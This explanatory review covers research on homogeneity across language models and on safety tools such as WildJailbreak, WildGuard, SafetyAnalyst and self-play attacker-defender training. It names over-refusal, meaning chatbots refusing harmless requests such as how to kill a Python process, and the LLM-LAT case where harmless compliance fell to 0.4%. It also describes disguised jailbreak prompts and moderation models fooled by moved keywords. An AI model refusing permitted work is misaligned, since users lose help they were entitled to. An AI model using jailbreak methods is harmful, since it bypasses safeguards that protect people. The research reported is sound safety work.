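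Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Combining several models may therefore add less variety than hoped. Jiang and colleagues did not establish why the answers are similar, but they suggest shared training data or training on text that other models wrote as possible causes.

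A second experiment dealt more directly with disagreement. The team collected 31,250 human ratings of answers, with 25 people judging each item, and compared them with the scores of reward models. These models learn from human ratings to score answers, and developers use them to train other models. Their scores tracked average human ratings less well when people disagreed or found the answers about equally good. If a reward model strongly prefers one of several equally good answers, training with it will push a chatbot towards that one.

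This result is plausible, but the method inflates it. When people rate a set of answers almost equally, their ratings contain little difference to predict, so the correlation would fall for any imperfect scorer. A more direct test would check whether reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people find equally good.

### Is the hivemind real?

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated part of the study with 15 newer models. They found nearly the same repetition within a single model, with an average similarity of 0.805, but disputed what it means.

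Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline. Jiang's team had compared its figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated queries, which is only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same question will have a good deal in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in one of the original experiments. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but pairs above 0.8 were still two to three times as common in that experiment as this explains.

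Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. This is the biggest gap in the case that a hivemind exists, because the fear is that AI will narrow human expression. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that do the same may just reflect human habits. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers for comparison, but did not use them because it suspected that language models had written most of them.

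The critics also rejected the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang's team had reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer's team relabelled answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% weaving. This corrects the claim of two clusters but makes the models look even more alike. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tested, so the example exaggerates how similar the models' answers are in general.

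Jiang and colleagues are more cautious in the current version of *Artificial Hivemind*. They now describe the clusters as "visually prominent regions" in a simplified plot and state that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

### Can prompts or training restore variety?

Jiang's team tried one quick way to make models' answers more varied, a method called min-p that changes how a model picks its next word. It reduced extreme repetition but left most answers similar, and the researchers concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, and that no one had shown that min-p increases variety. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* presents changes to training as one part of the solution.

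The critics tested a simpler fix, rewording the prompt. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how much its answers varied. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the critics did not check whether the answers were any good.

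*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025), which Jiang co-authored, provides some of the missing evidence that training can help. Each training example describes a source, such as one person's survey responses, then lists outputs from it in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. At first it has only the description, so it does best by giving each plausible output the right probability. As it sees more outputs, it can adapt to that source. The method thus trains distributional and steerable pluralism together.

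The researchers applied it to three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each retrained model with its pretrained version, which has only learned to predict text, and its standard chat version, which has also learned to follow instructions. On tasks with many valid answers, the retrained Gemma model, given only a description, produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with about six for the better of the other two Gemma versions. The retrained models also matched the proportions of people giving each answer better than the pretrained ones in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

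The results were weaker on 100 prompts from the *Artificial Hivemind* project. The retrained Gemma model produced more distinct usable answers than the chat version, but did not significantly outperform the pretrained version when both had a few example conversations to follow. It often failed to meet requirements such as "in five words". The retrained models also did worse than chat models on standard tests of ability. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single answer and covering the full range of answers may conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models for each, or a way to combine them when answering a question.

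## How do Jiang's safety tools separate harmful requests from harmless ones?

A chatbot can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one because it looks harmful. The second error is called over-refusal. For example, someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, and a chatbot over-refuses if it replies that it can't help with violence.

Training against one error tends to make the other worse. If every safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. A rival safety method, LLM-LAT, made a Llama model refuse nearly all harmful prompts but cut the share of harmless prompts it answered on one test from 92.4% to 0.4%.

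Jiang's safety work tries to catch more harmful requests while mistaking fewer harmless ones for harmful. In 2024 she led the project that produced WildJailbreak, a training dataset. She also co-authored WildGuard and SafetyAnalyst, which are moderation models. These are separate from the model that answers the user, and they label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless.

### Teaching a model with harmless look-alikes

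A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected jailbreaks from real users' conversations with chatbots and used them to make a training dataset, WildJailbreak. It has about 262,000 prompts of four kinds, each with a suitable answer.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
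| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A request for a list of undercover agents working abroad |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | How to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi |
| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | A convoluted request for a patient's therapy records |
| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | A convoluted question about prejudice against left-handed people |

GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts. The harmless ones share keywords with harmful requests or deal with a sensitive topic innocently. Language models then reworded plain prompts of both kinds to make the disguised ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, refusing the harmful prompts and complying with the harmless ones.

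Without the disguised harmless prompts, convoluted wording would be a reliable sign of harm in the training data, and a model could learn to refuse any convoluted prompt.

To test this, the researchers trained versions of a small Llama 2 model on 300,000 examples of ordinary instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The version trained on all four kinds of WildJailbreak prompts used 50,000 of each.

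| Safety data added | Complied with plain harmful prompts | Complied with disguised harmful prompts | Refused plain harmless prompts | Refused disguised harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |

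The model trained only on harmful prompts was the hardest to jailbreak, but it refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data almost eliminated that problem and lowered resistance to disguised attacks by 1.5 points. On plain prompts, it reduced over-refusal only from 10.0% to 8.8%. Training on plain prompts gave little protection against disguised ones, and training on disguised prompts gave only partial protection against plain ones.

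The safety training did little damage to the model's general ability. Its score on one test of following instructions fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, while its score on a test of longer conversations rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10. Training on as few as 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but in a smaller version of the experiment the team needed up to 60,000 to get more than 95% of responses right.

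The 1.7% figure makes the model look safer than it is, because the team made the disguised test prompts in the same way as the training prompts. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, compliance still fell sharply, from 66.0% to 14.0%. Training on safety datasets that were already public lowered it only to 27.3%. On undisguised harmful prompts, the model trained on those older datasets complied slightly more often than the one trained without safety data. The researchers suspect this is because the older datasets mark which of two answers is better, and the better one may still be poor.

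### WildGuard's three labels

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), on which Jiang is joint second author, presents a moderation model for developers who can't retrain a chatbot and for those who can but still need to measure its errors. The model, also called WildGuard, has 7 billion parameters and takes a prompt and, optionally, a chatbot's answer. It gives up to three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

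The refusal label lets researchers count over-refusals, in which a chatbot refuses a harmless request. A tool that only detects harm would give the same label to a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process and to a correct explanation, because both answers are harmless.

WildGuard was trained on 86,759 items. Most were synthetic prompts, both plain and disguised, made much like those in WildJailbreak. The rest came from real conversations and older safety datasets. GPT-4 checked the labels on many of the synthetic answers. In a sample of 500 items, the labels matched the majority of human annotators 92% of the time for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful answers. Because WildGuard was trained partly on GPT-4's judgments, it is less surprising that it came close to GPT-4 in later tests.

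For the main test, three people labelled each of 1,725 prompt-and-answer pairs, and the majority decided the label. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on refusals but only 0.55 on harmful prompts and 0.50 on harmful answers. People evidently disagree a good deal about what is harmful, and a majority label hides this, much as Delphi's single verdicts did.

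The scores below are F1 scores, calculated as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged items that are harmful and R is the share of harmful items that the tool flags. False alarms lower P and missed harms lower R, so both kinds of error lower F1.

| Task | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Best other open tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, all | 88.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |
| Harmful prompts, disguised only | 85.5 | 81.6 | 74.5 |
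| Harmful answers | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Refusals | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.1 |

WildGuard most clearly outperformed other open tools at detecting refusals and disguised harmful prompts. It was slightly worse than MD-Judge, an existing tool, at detecting harmful answers.

Rao and colleagues also used WildGuard as a filter around a chatbot with weak safeguards, replacing its answer with a refusal whenever WildGuard detected harm. Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak's test set then succeeded 2.4% of the time instead of 79.8%, and the chatbot refused one of 250 disguised harmless prompts. The best of the other filters let 12.4% of the jailbreaks through and refused 16.0% of the harmless prompts. These prompts closely resemble WildGuard's training data, which gave it an advantage.

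### Does WildGuard still hold up?

Some newer models slightly outperform WildGuard. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared moderation models on nine test datasets and averaged their F1 scores over WildGuard's three tasks. WildGuard scored 81.7, their own RealGuard 84.9 and the best version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 84.5. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released a year after WildGuard, scored 12 points lower than WildGuard on harmful prompts and 13 points lower on harmful answers. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples, about 14 times as many as WildGuard.

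Part of Qwen3Guard's lead depends on how its users treat its third label, "controversial", which covers cases between safe and unsafe. On harmful prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 83.7 when the researchers counted controversial cases as safe and 76.6 when they counted them as unsafe. WildGuard scored 77.8.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) criticise the design that WildGuard shares with most moderation models. Because these models learn to predict only a short verdict, they can rely on giveaway phrases instead of the whole text. In one demonstration, moving the words "credit card details" to another part of a harmless prompt reversed some models' verdicts. The researchers still took 29.3% of the 40,000 training examples for their alternative from WildGuard's data.

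Other groups use these resources to test their models. Alibaba's researchers generally followed WildGuard's evaluation set-up in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and *PGuard* (November 2026) still included WildGuard among eight moderation models for comparison. Jiang writes in her research statement that the language models Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 and the reward model Skywork-Reward adopted her team's safety resources, and that WildGuard had more than 230,000 downloads. Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 come from Ai2, where Jiang and her colleagues built the datasets, so use by other laboratories is better evidence of wider influence.

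### SafetyAnalyst: adding up harms and benefits

WildGuard doesn't explain its labels, and it has to be retrained to change what it counts as harmful. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tried to solve both problems with a system that lists reasons and adds them up. Jiang contributed feedback and guidance.

SafetyAnalyst starts by assuming that a chatbot answers a prompt helpfully. It lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. It then rates each effect's likelihood (low, medium or high) and extent (from minor to major), and labels whether it is immediate. Five large language models, including GPT-4o, produced 18.5 million such details for about 19,000 prompts. The team used these details to train two small models, one to list harms and one to list benefits.

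The system then scores each effect on the list by multiplying the weights for its type of action, likelihood, extent and immediacy. It adds up the harm scores, subtracts the discounted benefit scores, and labels the prompt harmful if the total is above zero.

Suppose someone asks how to find out who owns a house. With invented numbers, and just one harm and one benefit, the calculation might go like this:

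- The harm is that the owner loses some privacy. Privacy has a weight of 0.5, the likelihood 0.5 and the extent 0.8, so the harm counts for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2.
- The benefit is that a neighbour can tell the owner about a fallen tree. The likelihood has a weight of 1, the extent 0.75 and the discount for benefits is 0.4, so the benefit counts for 1 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Both effects are immediate, so the numbers stay the same. The total is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the verdict is "harmless". If a company that cares more about privacy raises that weight from 0.5 to 1, the harm doubles to 0.4, the total becomes +0.1, and the verdict changes to "harmful" without retraining.

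Li and colleagues report that SafetyAnalyst detects harmful prompts with an average F1 score of 81.2, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4 and 71.7 for WildGuard. The comparison makes SafetyAnalyst look better than it is because the average counts every prompt equally, and one benchmark with 9,450 prompts makes up 55% of it. WildGuard did badly on that benchmark, partly because it missed harmful prompts in languages such as Tamil and Marathi. If the six sets of results count equally, WildGuard scores 87.0 and SafetyAnalyst scores 86.6.

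Most of the benchmarks also contain only harmful prompts, so a tool that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. WildGuard's own test set is the only one that includes harmless prompts. On that set, WildGuard scored 91.7 on plain prompts and 85.5 on disguised ones, while SafetyAnalyst scored 90.9 and 79.6. SafetyAnalyst is also slower, taking about six seconds per prompt compared with a fifth of a second for WildGuard.

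### Can its reasons be trusted, and who sets the weights?

SafetyAnalyst computes its verdict only from the reasons it lists, so anyone can check how the verdict follows from them. An ordinary chatbot's explanation of a decision may have little to do with how the chatbot reached it.

The items on the list are less reliable. Human raters judged the harms plausible in only 54.4% of ratings and the benefits plausible in 56.1%. Li and colleagues describe this as broad agreement, which overstates the result. The system can also miss an obvious danger. When it analyzed a request for a post encouraging parents to feed honey to babies, it did not list the physical harm to the babies.

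The system may reach mostly correct verdicts despite getting many reasons wrong partly because it lists so many harms. Multiplying the team's reported averages gives about 210 harms for a harmful prompt and 90 for a harmless one, so the totals can differ even if many individual items are implausible. In another experiment, randomly shuffling the likelihoods lowered F1 on plain WildJailbreak prompts from 88.8 to 76.6, but shuffling the extents or the weights for benefits changed it by less than half a point. The extent labels that users see, such as "substantial", therefore had almost no influence on the system's accuracy.

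The team set the 28 default weights to the values that best reproduced the labels of 500 WildJailbreak prompts, half of them harmful. Researchers had instructed GPT-4 to write the original prompts as either harmful or harmless, so the default weights largely reflect the idea of harm in those instructions and in GPT-4's output. Under these weights, a benefit counts about 8% as much as a comparable harm. Li and colleagues suggest that WildJailbreak's labels may not sufficiently reflect the benefits of a helpful answer, which could make over-refusal harder to reduce.

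An operator can change the weights by hand or fit them to labels from a particular community, which would be a form of steerable pluralism. But the team did not test this with real communities, and the available weights limit what an operator can express. For example, Li and colleagues suggest that a business could give more weight to financial loss, but the 28 weights cover types of harmful action, not types of effect. The operator also chooses the weights, and the people affected may never see them. If the operator publishes them, SafetyAnalyst makes it easier to argue about where to draw the line between harmful and harmless requests.

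### Training against a moving target

WildJailbreak is a fixed collection, so it can't cover attacks that people invent later. In the self-play project that Jiang co-led, Liu, Jiang and colleagues had a single model alternate between writing attacks and defending against them, with WildGuard as the judge. They rewarded the attacker for provoking either harmful answers or refusals of harmless requests. Across four models that already had safety training, scores for handling harmful prompts improved by an average of 33% to 45%. The models refused slightly fewer plain harmless prompts, but 1 to 5 percentage points more of the disguised harmless ones.
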